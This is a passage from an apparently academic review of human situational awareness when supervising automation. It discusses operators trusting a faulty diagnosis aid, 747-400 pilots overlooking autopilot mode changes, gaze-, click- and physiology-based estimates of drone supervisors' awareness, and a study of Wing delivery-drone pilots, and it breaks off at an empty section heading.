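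Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had left out a necessary check. The other 5 had made all the necessary checks, but 4 of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings. Only 1 of the 11 knew about all the contradictory information, and he could give no clear reason for following the aid. Among the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

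Manzey and colleagues conclude that the four students had looked without seeing, as pilots sometimes do when they look at an indicator and miss a mode change. This is the most plausible explanation, but the recall answers do not prove it. The students were questioned after they had made their decisions, so someone who had read the nitrogen flow correctly and then forgotten it might have guessed a normal value because it fitted the diagnosis they had just accepted. The students who rejected the diagnosis remembered better, but this does not prove it either, because a reading that reveals an error is easier to remember than one that seems routine.

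The student who could not recall the relation between two readings may have seen both numbers but not understood that they contradicted the aid's diagnosis. In Endsley's terms, this would be a failure at level 2 (understanding), while misreading the flow is a failure at level 1 (perception). Manzey and colleagues consider misunderstanding unlikely because the students were well trained and the contradiction was clear. However, even well-trained people occasionally misunderstand something, and the argument concerns only a handful of students.

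Questioning students before they decide would provide better evidence. The experimenters could stop the simulation just after a student opened the contradictory reading and ask for its value. A student who had not taken the reading in would answer wrongly, while one who was about to discount it or trust the aid over it would answer correctly. The experimenters could then ask what the value implied, to find out whether the student had understood it. They would have to do this on only a few faults, or the students would learn to memorise every reading.

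An eye tracker would show whether students had looked at the reading during the 10 seconds it was visible. If they had not, that would suggest they had not taken it in, though even a long fixation would not prove that they had understood it. Confidence ratings could also help, because students who had noticed nothing should be as confident as usual, while those who knew of a contradiction would probably be less confident.

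Experimenters could distinguish students who discounted a reading from those who trusted the aid over it by asking how likely the sensor was to be faulty. They could also vary what they told students about the reliability of the sensors and the aid. Students who discounted readings should reject more wrong diagnoses when they believed the sensors were reliable. Those who trusted the aid over the readings should respond more to a warning about the aid. Such a warning might also make inattentive students read more carefully, so experimenters would still need to ask students what they had seen.

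### What a missing check reveals

When an operator accepts a diagnosis without opening a necessary reading, this is strong evidence that they did not verify the diagnosis. The other readings could not rule out every alternative diagnosis, and the operator could not have seen the unopened reading in peripheral vision because the display hid it.

The inference from score to understanding depends on whether the operator accepted or rejected the diagnosis. An operator needs all the necessary readings to confirm a diagnosis, but a single contradictory reading can be enough to reject it. An operator who finds the contradiction on the first click and stops there may have a low score despite an excellent understanding of the situation.

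Performance will not usually show who has skipped checks. When the aid was right, nearly all the students who used it ordered the correct repair, including those who had skipped readings. Skipping them mattered only when the aid failed, so if a system rarely fails, there are few chances to find out who has stopped checking.

A complete set of checks is weaker evidence that an operator has understood the situation. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, 11 students opened everything and followed the wrong diagnosis, while 24 students rejected it. Even if all 24 had also opened everything, 31% of the students with complete checks (11 of 35) would have followed the wrong advice. The share is higher if any of the 24 skipped a check. In the experiment with 88 students, the same calculation gives at least 6% (5 of 82). These figures differ too much for a researcher to safely use either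 as the expected error rate for another aid or other operators.

Recording only whether people follow wrong advice gives little information about how they reached their decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested 1,592 members of the public and found that they changed a visual identification to match incorrect advice from an AI system in 9% of trials. In the harder trials, the experimenters had hidden a feature needed to verify the advice, so some of those who followed it may have checked everything they could.

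## Airline pilots and the display of automatic modes

Airline pilots have far more experience than the AutoCAMS students, but their automation is harder to follow, because what it does with a setting depends on its mode.

### Modes and the annunciator

A mode is a rule that the autopilot follows. In one mode it holds the current altitude, and in another it descends at a rate the pilot has set. Modern airliners have more than 20 modes, and several are active at once, because pitch (nose up or down), roll and engine thrust each have their own mode.

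Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a Boeing 757 captain whose first officer set a target of 6,100 feet and chose "flight level change" mode for the descent. In that mode, the aircraft descends to the target regardless of any altitude limits on the way. The aircraft was soon at about 9,400 feet, just before a point it had to cross at 10,000 feet or above.

Modes also change without a pilot's command. When a climbing aircraft reaches the selected altitude, for example, the autopilot switches to a mode that holds it there. Hutchins, in *The integrated mode management interface*, counts anticipating these changes as part of managing the modes, along with selecting them and understanding their consequences. Pilots can follow the changes on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations on each pilot's main display. On the 747-400, a green box surrounds a new mode for ten seconds. The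 annunciator shows the mode's name but not what the aircraft will do in it.

### Twenty pilots in a 747-400 simulator

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of how well pilots keep track of modes. They tested ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each pilot made a simulated flight of about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the second pilot. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions, and afterwards tested their knowledge of the automation.

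*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) lists the events the experimenters planted in the flight. Some were ordinary disruptions, such as a late runway change that required the pilot to set up the automation again. Three times, the experimenters replaced a label on the annunciator with one that was wrong for that phase of the flight. The false label stayed up for several minutes while the aircraft behaved normally. In another event, a new cruising altitude led to a real mode change that would stop the aircraft from descending on schedule.

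In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), the pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display and 25% looking at the navigation display. They spent only 2.5% looking at the annunciator, in glances that lasted 0.40 seconds on average. That works out to about 225 glances an hour, or one every 16 seconds, so the pilots looked at the annunciator quite often but very briefly.

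Many of these glances came at the wrong time to catch a mode change. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report that pilots did not look within 20 seconds at 34% of the changes they had made themselves, 31% of the automatic changes they probably expected and 40% of the automatic changes they probably did not expect.

Even these figures are better than chance, either because the green box attracted the pilots' eyes or because they were checking on purpose. The researchers recorded the pitch, roll and thrust labels as separate areas of interest. If the pilots had glanced at random and equally often at all three, they would have looked at each label about once every 48 seconds and missed about two-thirds of changes (e^(−20/48) ≈ 0.66).

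### Pilots who looked and did not react

Eleven of the 20 pilots looked at the first false label, and ten looked at each of the other two (Sarter gives the range as 10 to 12). In these 31 cases, only one pilot called out the mode as wrong.

The real mode change involved vertical navigation (VNAV), in which the autopilot follows the altitudes programmed for the route. In one submode, VNAV PTH, the aircraft begins its descent automatically at the planned point, while in another, VNAV ALT, it stays level. When the pilots entered the new cruising altitude, the system switched to VNAV ALT, and they had to restore VNAV PTH before the descent.

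| | Noticed or corrected | Looked but did not react | No recorded look |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels (20 pilots, three times each) | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| VNAV ALT before the descent (20 pilots) | 4 | 9 | 7 |

For VNAV ALT, the last column also includes pilots whose eye-tracking data were lost, and some of the 29 missing looks at false labels may have the same cause. A pilot might also have seen a label in peripheral vision. Some of the recorded looks may have been at something else, because the labels are small and an eye tracker can easily assign a look to the wrong one of two neighbouring items.

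The false labels are also weak evidence about awareness because nothing else was wrong. A pilot who saw an odd label, checked the altitude and airspeed and found them normal might have dismissed it without speaking. VNAV ALT is a better test because it had consequences and required the pilot to act. Nine pilots looked at the label and did not act. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

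Pilots can also miss a wrong mode when it is already changing the flight path. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett had 12 airline pilots fly landing approaches in a mode that controls the angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter secretly switched to the mode that controls vertical speed, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 did not detect this until the aircraft was well off its path.

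### Knowledge and salience

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens explained much of this by gaps in the pilots' mental models, their understanding of how the automation works. Pilots use a mental model to judge when a mode is likely to change, and so when to look. They also use it to judge which mode should appear and what follows if a different one does. A pilot who knows that a new cruising altitude can bring up VNAV ALT will look for it and recognise it as a problem, while one who knows only that the aircraft should be "in VNAV" may read the same label and accept it.

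Mumaw argued in 2000 that airlines taught pilots how to operate the automation but too little about why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. Pilots were expected to learn the rest on the job, where they got little feedback about the state of the system and its behaviour could seem inconsistent.

The rival explanation is that the display does too little to attract attention. SA Technologies (2000), Endsley's company, reported that pilots have trouble with automation partly because mode changes are not salient, though it also listed inadequate mental models as a cause. The annunciator is also separate from the panel where pilots select modes, so a pilot can press a button on the panel without seeing which mode results.

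The timing of pilots' looks gives the salience account some support. Sarter describes a 2006 experiment by Björklund and colleagues in which 12 pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London. The pilots looked at 47% of mode changes within ten seconds and at another 13% in the next ten. If they had looked at the same share of the remaining changes in the second interval, that figure would have been about 25%. The highlighting of new modes may have drawn their eyes early on and then stopped. But pilots who have just selected a mode also have a reason to check it straight away.

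Comparing expected with unexpected changes does not establish whether knowledge guides pilots' gaze. If it does, pilots should look more reliably at changes they expect. They did miss fewer expected automatic changes than unexpected ones (31% against 40%), but they missed 34% of the changes they had commanded themselves, which they must have expected most. Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference between pilots' own changes and automatic ones. Pilots may feel no need to check a change they have commanded.

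Airline procedure required the pilots in Björklund's study to verify each mode change on the annunciator and then call it out. In 114 of their 146 callouts, the pilot who spoke had not yet looked at it. These pilots were apparently reporting what they expected the automation to do. A callout is therefore poor evidence that a pilot has read the annunciator, even when it names the right mode.

Low salience can explain why pilots did not look at a label, but it explains less well why nine looked at VNAV ALT and did not intervene, since a brighter box would have drawn their eyes to a label they had already seen. A better display might still have helped them. VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH differ by three letters, which a pilot can easily misread in a glance of 0.40 seconds, and a message that the aircraft would not descend would have required no knowledge of submodes. The 2007 paper attributed the problem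 both to gaps in pilots' knowledge and to a system that showed too little of what it was doing.

As with AutoCAMS, freeze probes could separate misreading from misunderstanding. Diez and colleagues tested for something close to misreading in a 2001 experiment, which Sarter also describes. They interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked them to recall the instruments. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position well. They often knew that some mode was engaged but could not say which one, especially among the VNAV submodes. Each time they looked at an item they later recalled correctly, they tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer. This suggests that in many short glances, pilots confirm that a label is there without reading it, although five pilots is a very small sample and they may have seen no need to memorise labels that stayed on the display.

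### Comparing gaze with detection and performance

In *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues (2021) write that researchers can infer a pilot's situational awareness from the distribution and duration of fixations. Results from airline pilots support the narrower claim that looking at the right item helps in a particular task.

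In an experiment by van Dijk and colleagues (2011), the airspeed readings on the captain's and first officer's displays slowly drifted apart. Pilots who spent more time cross-checking the other pilot's display discovered the fault sooner. This cross-check was the one that would reveal the fault, which makes the comparison informative, but only six crews took part, and a pilot who already suspected a problem would also have looked across more. Zaal and colleagues (2021) tested 19 first officers as they monitored another pilot's flying. Those who met the flight's altitude and flap-setting challenges shifted their gaze towards the display that mattered most for each, while those who failed showed no clear shift.

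General measures of gaze are much less consistently related to performance. Mumaw and colleagues compare two studies of the share of time pilots spent looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is tilted. In a manual approach, the four best of 20 pilots looked at it more than the others did. But in an automated approach that had become unsafe to continue, the pilots who wrongly carried on to land looked at it more than those who did not.

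Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, recorded the gaze of 36 pilots, from students to holders of airline transport pilot certificates, as they landed a simulated light aircraft in poor visibility. Successful pilots, defined as those who stayed close enough to the correct path and speed, looked outside less, kept their gaze within a smaller area and returned to key instruments in more organised loops. But cloud hid the runway until late in the descent, so looking outside was mostly useless. In clear weather, looking outside so little could be dangerous. The pilots also flew by hand rather than supervising an autopilot, and the study compared gaze with flying performance, which is only indirect evidence of what they knew.

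Air traffic control is a closer parallel to the 747-400 results. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* describes a simulation in which people had to notice aircraft on conflicting courses and redirect them. With two aircraft, most errors came from not detecting the conflict, but with three, people usually detected it and failed to plan how to resolve it. An alert would help with the first kind of error, while the second calls for advice on what to do.

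Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze data with pilots' actions and statements, SA probes and knowledge tests. They suggest that taking the right action may be the best single sign of awareness, because it normally requires every earlier step to have succeeded, but it is not conclusive. The four pilots who restored VNAV PTH may have understood the danger, or they may have checked for that label out of habit, as they did before every descent.

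### Experts and novices

Experts scan differently from novices, but the differences don't reliably predict who will detect a problem. The best direct evidence comes from Brams and colleagues (2018), who asked 30 airline pilots and 28 people with no flying experience to find malfunctions on a cockpit instrument panel. The pilots took shorter looks, moved between instruments more often and looked at the relevant areas more. Among all participants, those who detected fewer malfunctions searched more exhaustively and jumped more often between distant instruments, presumably because they did not know where the fault would show and had to look everywhere.

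Other studies differ on how experts scan. Lounis and colleagues (2021) compared 16 professional pilots with 16 novices and found that the professionals looked at instruments more often and spread their gaze more widely. Harris and colleagues (2023) studied 18 airline pilots and found that the more experienced ones made fewer fixations, in a more predictable order. The results may differ because the first study compared professionals with complete beginners, while the second compared them with less experienced colleagues.

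Mumaw and colleagues found the same problem in the evidence that short looks are a mark of expertise. In four of the six studies usually cited for it, the novices were still working towards their first licence or just learning to fly by instruments. Airline pilots may all have learned to read an instrument quickly long before they are hired, so the length of their looks would be a poor guide to which of them will notice a fault. The 747-400 pilots were all experienced on that aircraft and their glances at the annunciator were short, but only four of the 20 made sure that the aircraft would descend.

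## Estimating a drone supervisor's awareness from gaze and clicks as the task runs

The researchers who tested the 747-400 pilots analysed the eye movements after the flights, so their analysis could not help pilots who had missed VNAV ALT. Other researchers want to estimate a supervisor's awareness during the task, without asking questions, so that the system can respond. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) suggests that the response could depend on the level at which awareness fails. The display could add alerts when perception is poor, combine information when understanding is poor and show forecasts when projection is poor. The system could also hand some tasks back to a supervisor whose awareness is declining, or take over tasks from one who has lost awareness completely.

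Such an estimate has to be very accurate, because lapses are rare. Suppose a supervisor loses track of the drones for 3 minutes in every hour, and an estimator flags 80% of those minutes but also 10% of the other 57. In an average hour it produces 2.4 correct warnings and 5.7 false ones. About 70% of the warnings are false, so the supervisor may soon ignore them all.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's gaze models

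Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010), at the United States Naval Research Laboratory, began with level 1 awareness, which should be the easiest to infer from looking. *Single operator, multiple robots* modelled perception in a person supervising several robots. It developed eye-movement measures of two processes, scanning the display and dividing attention among the objects on it, and used them to account for operators' awareness in a supervisory task. Neither process can be judged from the amount of looking alone, since an operator might look at one drone forty times and never at the other four.

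Ratwani and colleagues presented the model as groundwork for predicting awareness in real time. Explaining awareness in data already collected is an easier test than predicting it, because a researcher can choose the measures that happen to fit those data. The model also leaves out levels 2 and 3 of situational awareness.

Two members of the group had more success predicting a specific mistake, the postcompletion error, in which someone achieves the main goal but forgets a last step, such as taking the original document out of a photocopier. In *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, Ratwani and Trafton (2011) validated a gaze-based model of these errors on two tasks, then used it to warn people before they made one. The researchers could check every prediction because a computer can record whether someone skips the last step. To check predictions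 of awareness, they would have had to ask people questions.

*Situation Awareness Recovery* (2014), from the same laboratory, describes how people rebuild their awareness after an interruption. In the first experiment, people watched short videos of an operator at work, with or without an interruption, and then answered questions about the situation. In the second, they guided vehicles to targets themselves, and some had to break off to do a visual search in another panel. People recovering from an interruption took longer to resume the task, made shorter fixations, scanned more objects and were more likely to return to objects they had looked at before. The paper's explanation is that memories of goals and plans fade during the interruption, and familiar objects help to bring them back.

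These results make it harder to treat wide scanning as a sign of good awareness. A supervisor looking quickly from drone to drone may be keeping up with all of them, or may have just lost track and be trying to catch up. A program could tell the two apart if it had a record of an interruption, but it would have no such record if the supervisor had been daydreaming.

The laboratory's work on overload started from fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can supervise. In its simplest form,

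fan-out = 1 + NT/IT,

where NT is the time a robot can safely work alone and IT is the time the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can supervise five. Delays reduce the number. If the operator also takes 10 seconds to notice that a drone needs help, each drone effectively takes up 20 seconds, and fan-out falls to three.

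Fan-out is an average, but the demands on a supervisor change from moment to moment. Gartenberg, Trafton and colleagues therefore built a model that combined the current time constraints with where the operator was looking (*Dynamic Operator Overload*, 2014). It predicted when an operator would fail to stop a drone from being damaged in a hazard area, and it still worked when the researchers varied the task. They then ran the model during the task and alerted operators to a threat whenever it predicted a failure. Operators who received these alerts had half the damage rate of those who did not.

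That is a large practical benefit, but it does not show how much gaze contributed. The simulation already contained the drones' paths and the hazard areas, so it could have issued alerts without eye tracking. A comparison with alerts based only on the paths would show whether gaze helped to prevent damage or avoid unnecessary warnings. The model also predicted damage rather than a lack of awareness, and damage can occur when an operator has seen the hazard but is too busy with another drone to act.

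### Gaze and awareness in other drone simulations

A few drone experiments have compared gaze with a more direct test of awareness. Coyne and Sibley (2015), in *Impact of Task Load and Gaze on Situation Awareness*, tracked the eyes of 20 people during two simulated 20-minute missions, each with three levels of task load. At each level the simulation paused, the drones and targets appeared at random places on the map, and participants had to move them back to where they had been. Under high load, participants spent less time looking at the map and reconstructed it less accurately.

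Coyne and Sibley conclude that gaze may be a useful predictor of awareness. This is plausible because people could learn the positions from the map. But more frequent events could have made people both look at the map less and forget the positions, so viewing and recall would both fall under high load even if neither affected the other. A better test would check whether, under the same load, people who looked at the map more remembered it better. As Mumaw and Billman point out, the share of time spent looking also omits when each look happened, and a glance just before the pause should help far more than one a minute earlier.

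Researchers can also ask a question and use gaze to time the answer. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked helicopter pilots about the location of drones under their control and measured how quickly their gaze reached the right one. This resembles SPAM, except that the pilot answers by looking instead of speaking. The measure is less ambiguous than ordinary gaze because the researcher knows what the pilot is looking for, but the question still interrupts the pilot and tests only knowledge of location.

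In *Virtual Observation for Assessment of Operator Situation Awareness*, Frische and Lüdtke (2012) of OFFIS, a German computer science institute, described an automatic technique meant to assess an operator's awareness continuously so that assistance could fit the operator's needs. They noted that existing alarm systems use the state of the environment to decide whether an operator needs help, and rarely consider what the operator is doing or looking at. An alarm may therefore interrupt someone who is already dealing with the problem. Frische and Lüdtke tried the technique with people supervising a swarm of highly autonomous drones, but they described the work as unfinished and the results as not yet statistically significant. The paper therefore offers a design, but no reliable evidence yet that its estimates are right.

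### Hidden states in the sequence of clicks

Supervisors' actions can also be logged continuously, without an eye tracker. The swarm experiments counted clicks but ignored their order. *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings* (Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) used the order of actions to look for patterns in the behaviour of 49 people. Each person supervised a team of simulated aerial and underwater drones for ten minutes, sending them to targets, steering them around threats and searching their camera images for objects. The log contained about 71 actions per person, or one every eight or nine seconds.

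The researchers first sorted the raw clicks into meaningful actions, such as selecting an underwater drone or adding a waypoint to an aerial drone's route. They then fitted hidden Markov models to the sequences of actions. These models assume that the operator is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe. Each state has one set of probabilities for the operator's actions and another for the next state. A program adjusts these probabilities to make the recorded sequences as likely as it can.

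In an invented example, the model has two states. In state A, 70% of actions change a route and 20% select a drone. In state B, 10% change a route and 80% select a drone. The operator stays in the same state from one action to the next 90% of the time.

1. Before the first action, the two states are equally likely.
2. The operator selects a drone. The probability of state B rises to (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.
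3. The operator may switch states before the next action, so the probability of B falls slightly, to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.
4. The operator selects a drone again, and the probability of B rises to about 92%.

The calculation shows only that selections tend to come together. It doesn't support calling state A "navigating" and state B "monitoring", as a researcher might, because an operator who clicks from drone to drone without reading anything would also appear to be in state B.

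Boussemart and colleagues compared three ways of training the model. For two of them, they first labelled actions as normal navigation, monitoring, the visual task or avoiding threats, and discarded the roughly 20% of the training data that the labels didn't cover. In the third, the model learned its states without labels. The researchers repeatedly trained on 46 people and tested on the other three, and the model trained without labels assigned the highest probability to the new people's actions.

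That model had four states. Three covered sending the medium-altitude drones to targets, navigating, and checking the drones' tasks and damage. Work on these drones took up most of the operators' time. The fourth state combined image searches by underwater drones with work on the high-altitude drones. In both models with labels, the high-altitude drones had neither their own state nor a clear place in another, although operators needed them to identify some of the targets.

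The researchers' main argument against labels is that nobody can observe what an operator is thinking, so an expert who labels the data is partly guessing. This is a good reason to distrust the labels, but it is an equally good reason to distrust any claim that the unlabelled states are mental ones. The model's better score means that it predicts clicks better, which is what it was trained to do.

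Researchers could test whether the states reveal awareness by pausing the task when the model places operators in different states and asking them SA probe questions. If operators in one state consistently knew less, and this held for new operators, the state would be a useful proxy for awareness. Boussemart and colleagues did not include such a test, and their aim was broader than measuring awareness.

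They also propose using the model to detect behaviour that departs from the patterns in its training data. But such a departure may be a sensible response to an unusual event, and the model could miss inadequate behaviour that is common. If most operators in the training data neglected the high-altitude drones, for example, neglect would be classed as normal. To identify it as a problem, the program would need a standard specifying which checks are required.

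Another weakness is that the model uses the order of actions but not the time between them. An operator who checks a drone after five seconds and one who checks it after two minutes can produce identical sequences, even though the second may have lost track of the drone in between. Boussemart and colleagues were working on a version that includes how long each state lasts. They also warn that the method may not suit jobs with long periods without interaction, such as supervising a nuclear power plant. Click logs also give the least evidence of whether the supervisor is paying attention in those jobs.

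### Predicting awareness from physiological signals

Sensors can record bodily signals even when the operator does nothing. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people, aged 20 to 38, with six sensors that recorded brain electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements and pupil size, heart activity, breathing, and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweating. The participants performed four simulated piloting tasks at once: watching dials and lights, taking over steering when the autopilot failed, changing radio frequencies, and managing fuel.

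The 24-minute simulation froze 12 times, at unpredictable intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, drawn from a bank of 91. They might be asked whether a pump was on (level 1), whether the fuel in a tank was rising (level 2) or whether the tank would go past its limit within 30 seconds (level 3). The researchers adjusted the scores for question difficulty and averaged each with the scores before and after it.

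They measured the accuracy of the predictions with Q², which compares the squared errors with those from guessing the average score every time:

Q² = 1 − (squared prediction errors ÷ squared errors from guessing the average).

The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. In the table, a combined model predicts separately from each sensor, then takes a weighted sum of those predictions.

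| Q² for predictions of awareness | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sensors, single model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six sensors, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| EEG only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracking only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Smith and colleagues also trained models on the same signals with the awareness scores shuffled, 50 times for each of the two methods that used all six sensors. No shuffled model did as well as the real one, so the signals carry some information about the scores, but not much. With a Q² of 0.41, the typical error is still about 77% of the error from guessing the average score (√0.59 ≈ 0.77). Lucky guesses on the yes-or-no questions also limit how accurate any model could be. The researchers say the predictions may not yet be useful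 for intervening in real operations.

The table does not show how well the models would work on a new person, because the researchers tested each model on unseen trials from participants whose other trials were in its training data. People differ in pupil size, heart activity and brain signals, and in how well they usually answer probes. A model could therefore do fairly well by, in effect, identifying the person from these signals and predicting their usual score. Such a model might fail on a new person, or miss a lapse by someone who was normally well informed.

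Averaging the scores makes the test easier still. The score for trial 5, for example, was an average of trials 4, 5 and 6, and the score for trial 6 of trials 5, 6 and 7. If trial 5 was in the test data and trial 6 in the training data, two-thirds of the answers behind the test score also went into a training score. Since a person's signals often change slowly, the model could have benefited from this overlap. Shuffling the scores removes that advantage along with any real relation, so comparison with the shuffled models cannot measure how much the overlap helped. A stricter test would leave out all of a person's trials at once.

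The averages also cover about six minutes of work. They may be suitable for deciding whether a supervisor can handle another drone for a while, but a supervisor can lose track of a drone in seconds.

Level 3 awareness was easier to predict than level 1, even from the eye tracker alone. One would expect the reverse if the models inferred awareness from what people had looked at. But the eye-tracking measures described general features of gaze, such as pupil size, blinking, fixation length and how repetitive the looking was. They did not record whether a participant had looked at a particular pump or dial. The models may instead have detected effort, tiredness or a busy period, which could affect forecasting more than remembering whether a light was red. If so, they could at best identify when a supervisor was likely to be poorly informed, but not what the supervisor had missed.

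EEG and eye tracking, the two most useful sensors, together did about as well as all six sensors except at level 2, so they could replace the full set for many purposes. But the study's EEG electrodes are poorly suited to ordinary work because they often took the longest to fit and are sensitive to movement.

### Feeding gaze back to the operator

A simpler system reminds supervisors where they have not looked, without estimating their awareness, much as some cars warn drivers who look away from the road. *EyeFrame* (2015) tested such a system in a game in which robots rescued people and puppies from a burning building. Each robot wandered around its own floor, shown in a separate panel, and the player could earn points faster by sending it directly to a target. Players supervised four robots at first and ten by the end.

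An eye tracker recorded when the player last looked at each panel. A red frame marked the panel the player had neglected longest, and a paler frame marked the next longest. Each frame disappeared once the player had looked at its panel for about a third of a second. One group of players had these frames, another had frames that moved at random, and a third had none. The analysis covers 42 players.

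Players with the helpful frames rescued more targets, especially with seven or more panels, where the difference was about one standard deviation. They were quicker to send robots towards new targets and to help robots that were waiting. They also divided their time more evenly, while players in the other groups favoured the middle of the screen. The random frames did not help, so the benefit came from the information in the frames rather than their novelty or colour. Pupils were smaller with helpful frames than with random ones, which suggests less mental effort, but did not differ significantly between helpful frames and none.

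The experiment had no SA probes, so the players' better performance does not show that they were more aware of the situation. By visiting each panel more regularly, they may well have learned more about where the robots and targets were. But they could also have followed the frames from panel to panel, dealt with what they found and remembered little of it. The frames were explicitly designed to save players from having to remember where they had looked, so players who used them as intended might have known less about which panels they had neglected and still scored more points.

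Researchers could test these possibilities with freeze probes about where the targets were and which robots were waiting. They could also switch off the frames without warning. Players who had built a good picture of the whole building should keep doing well for a while, whereas those who had relied on the frames should get worse immediately.

The frames also worked because new targets appeared in every panel of the game in much the same way, so the panel left longest was usually the one most likely to need attention. Real drones differ in how fast their situation changes and how serious a missed event would be, which the dial experiments and the SEEV model take into account. A supervisor who followed reminders that treated every drone equally might leave a drone in difficult terrain to check one that was parked. *EyeFrame* has since gained weights for panels that matter more or need more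 frequent input, and a version that follows the mouse for people without an eye tracker. Someone still has to choose those weights, and a third of a second on a panel removes the frame whether or not the supervisor has noticed what is there.

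## Commercial pilots supervising delivery drones

Delivery companies want each pilot to supervise more drones, so regulators need to know whether pilots' awareness declines as the number grows. In the United States, an operation flying beyond the pilot's sight might now manage a handful of drones at a time under a waiver. AIN's *drone industry faces talent crunch* (2026) reports that proposed federal rules (Part 108) could raise that number to 100 or 200, with people mostly overseeing automated flights. The final rules were still under review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

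In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) from Oregon State University tested six working pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, with up to 96 simulated drones in flight. They recorded the pilots' gaze, display use and answers to situational awareness probes. They concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance. The pilots coped well with the larger fleet, but the probes were too easy to show whether their awareness had stayed the same.

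### The pilot's task

Wing's drones collect orders, deliver them and return to base without help. The pilot can pause the system, which stops more drones from leaving for deliveries, or order drones to land immediately. Pilots rarely use the landing command, and the experiment left it out. The task was therefore to watch the airspace and the weather and decide whether to pause.

One monitor showed Wing's interface, a map of the drones with a few lines of weather report in a corner. The other showed a chat window and an air-traffic display with the positions of crewed aircraft. Pilots had to pause if a crewed aircraft below a certain altitude entered the display's inner circle or was on course to do so.

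Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first session, the target was 25–30 drones in flight, and three pilots supervised drones from 10 bases while the other three had 24 bases. In the second, all six pilots had 24 bases and a target of 80–100 drones. The average was about 30 drones in the first session and 76 in the second. The second average fell below the target because the simulator produced only about 62 drones in the second week of testing, compared with 90 in the first week. The researchers could not find out why.

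Both sessions had six ten-minute parts in the same order: a quiet period, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, another quiet period, encounters with two crewed aircraft, a third quiet period, and a change of weather. The researchers planned the encounters so that pilots had to watch the aircraft but did not need to pause. The bad weather required them to pause for the rest of the session.

### Where the pilots looked and what they clicked on

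Pilots directed 44–45% of their fixations at the traffic display in the first session and 54% in the second. The share on Wing's interface fell from 23% to 19%, so pilots spent a smaller share of their fixations on the drones when there were more of them. This could be a sensible response if the drones can fly safely without close supervision and the danger comes from other aircraft, but it could also be complacency. The gaze data cannot distinguish between these explanations without a standard for which checks the drones require.

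Pilots' eyes moved towards the encounter aircraft. Adams and colleagues divided the traffic display into 16 cells. In the second session, the single crewed aircraft appeared in a cell that pilots had mostly ignored, and they fixated on that cell three times as often as in the first quiet period. When two aircraft appeared, the time pilots spent looking at the corner of the display that gave details of an aircraft rose more than sixfold. The cell counts are approximate, because pilots could zoom the map and the software didn't record when they did. In one first-session group, the two encounter aircraft were close to the edge of their cell, and fixations on that cell fell by 7% while those on a neighbouring cell more than quadrupled.

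The researchers also used video to count the pilots' interactions, including clicking or hovering over an aircraft for information, zooming, consulting the paper manual and asking questions. About 72% of interactions were with the traffic display, and in most of those the pilots were seeking information about crewed aircraft. Totals ranged from 83 to 548 per session. The table shows averages for each ten-minute part, combining both sessions, alongside the probe results.

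| | Fixations per pilot | Interactions per pilot | Probes answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet periods | 811 | 37 | 100% |
| One crewed aircraft | 903 | 53 | 100% |
| Two crewed aircraft | 918 | 30 | 92% |
| Change of weather | 909 | 35 | 75% |

Fixations rose by a similar amount in all three events, but interactions rose only in the event with one crewed aircraft. An employer could not have told from either measure that the change of weather caused the most trouble.

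Clicks and gaze could also give opposite impressions of the pilots' attention. In the second session's encounter with two aircraft, Adams and colleagues recorded no interactions with Wing's interface but 1,352 fixations on it, more than in any other part of that session. From a click log alone, the pilots would have appeared to be ignoring their drones. The zero may be an undercount, because the interactions with Wing's interface recorded for the separate parts of the session add up to 45 fewer than the overall total.

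### The missed change of weather

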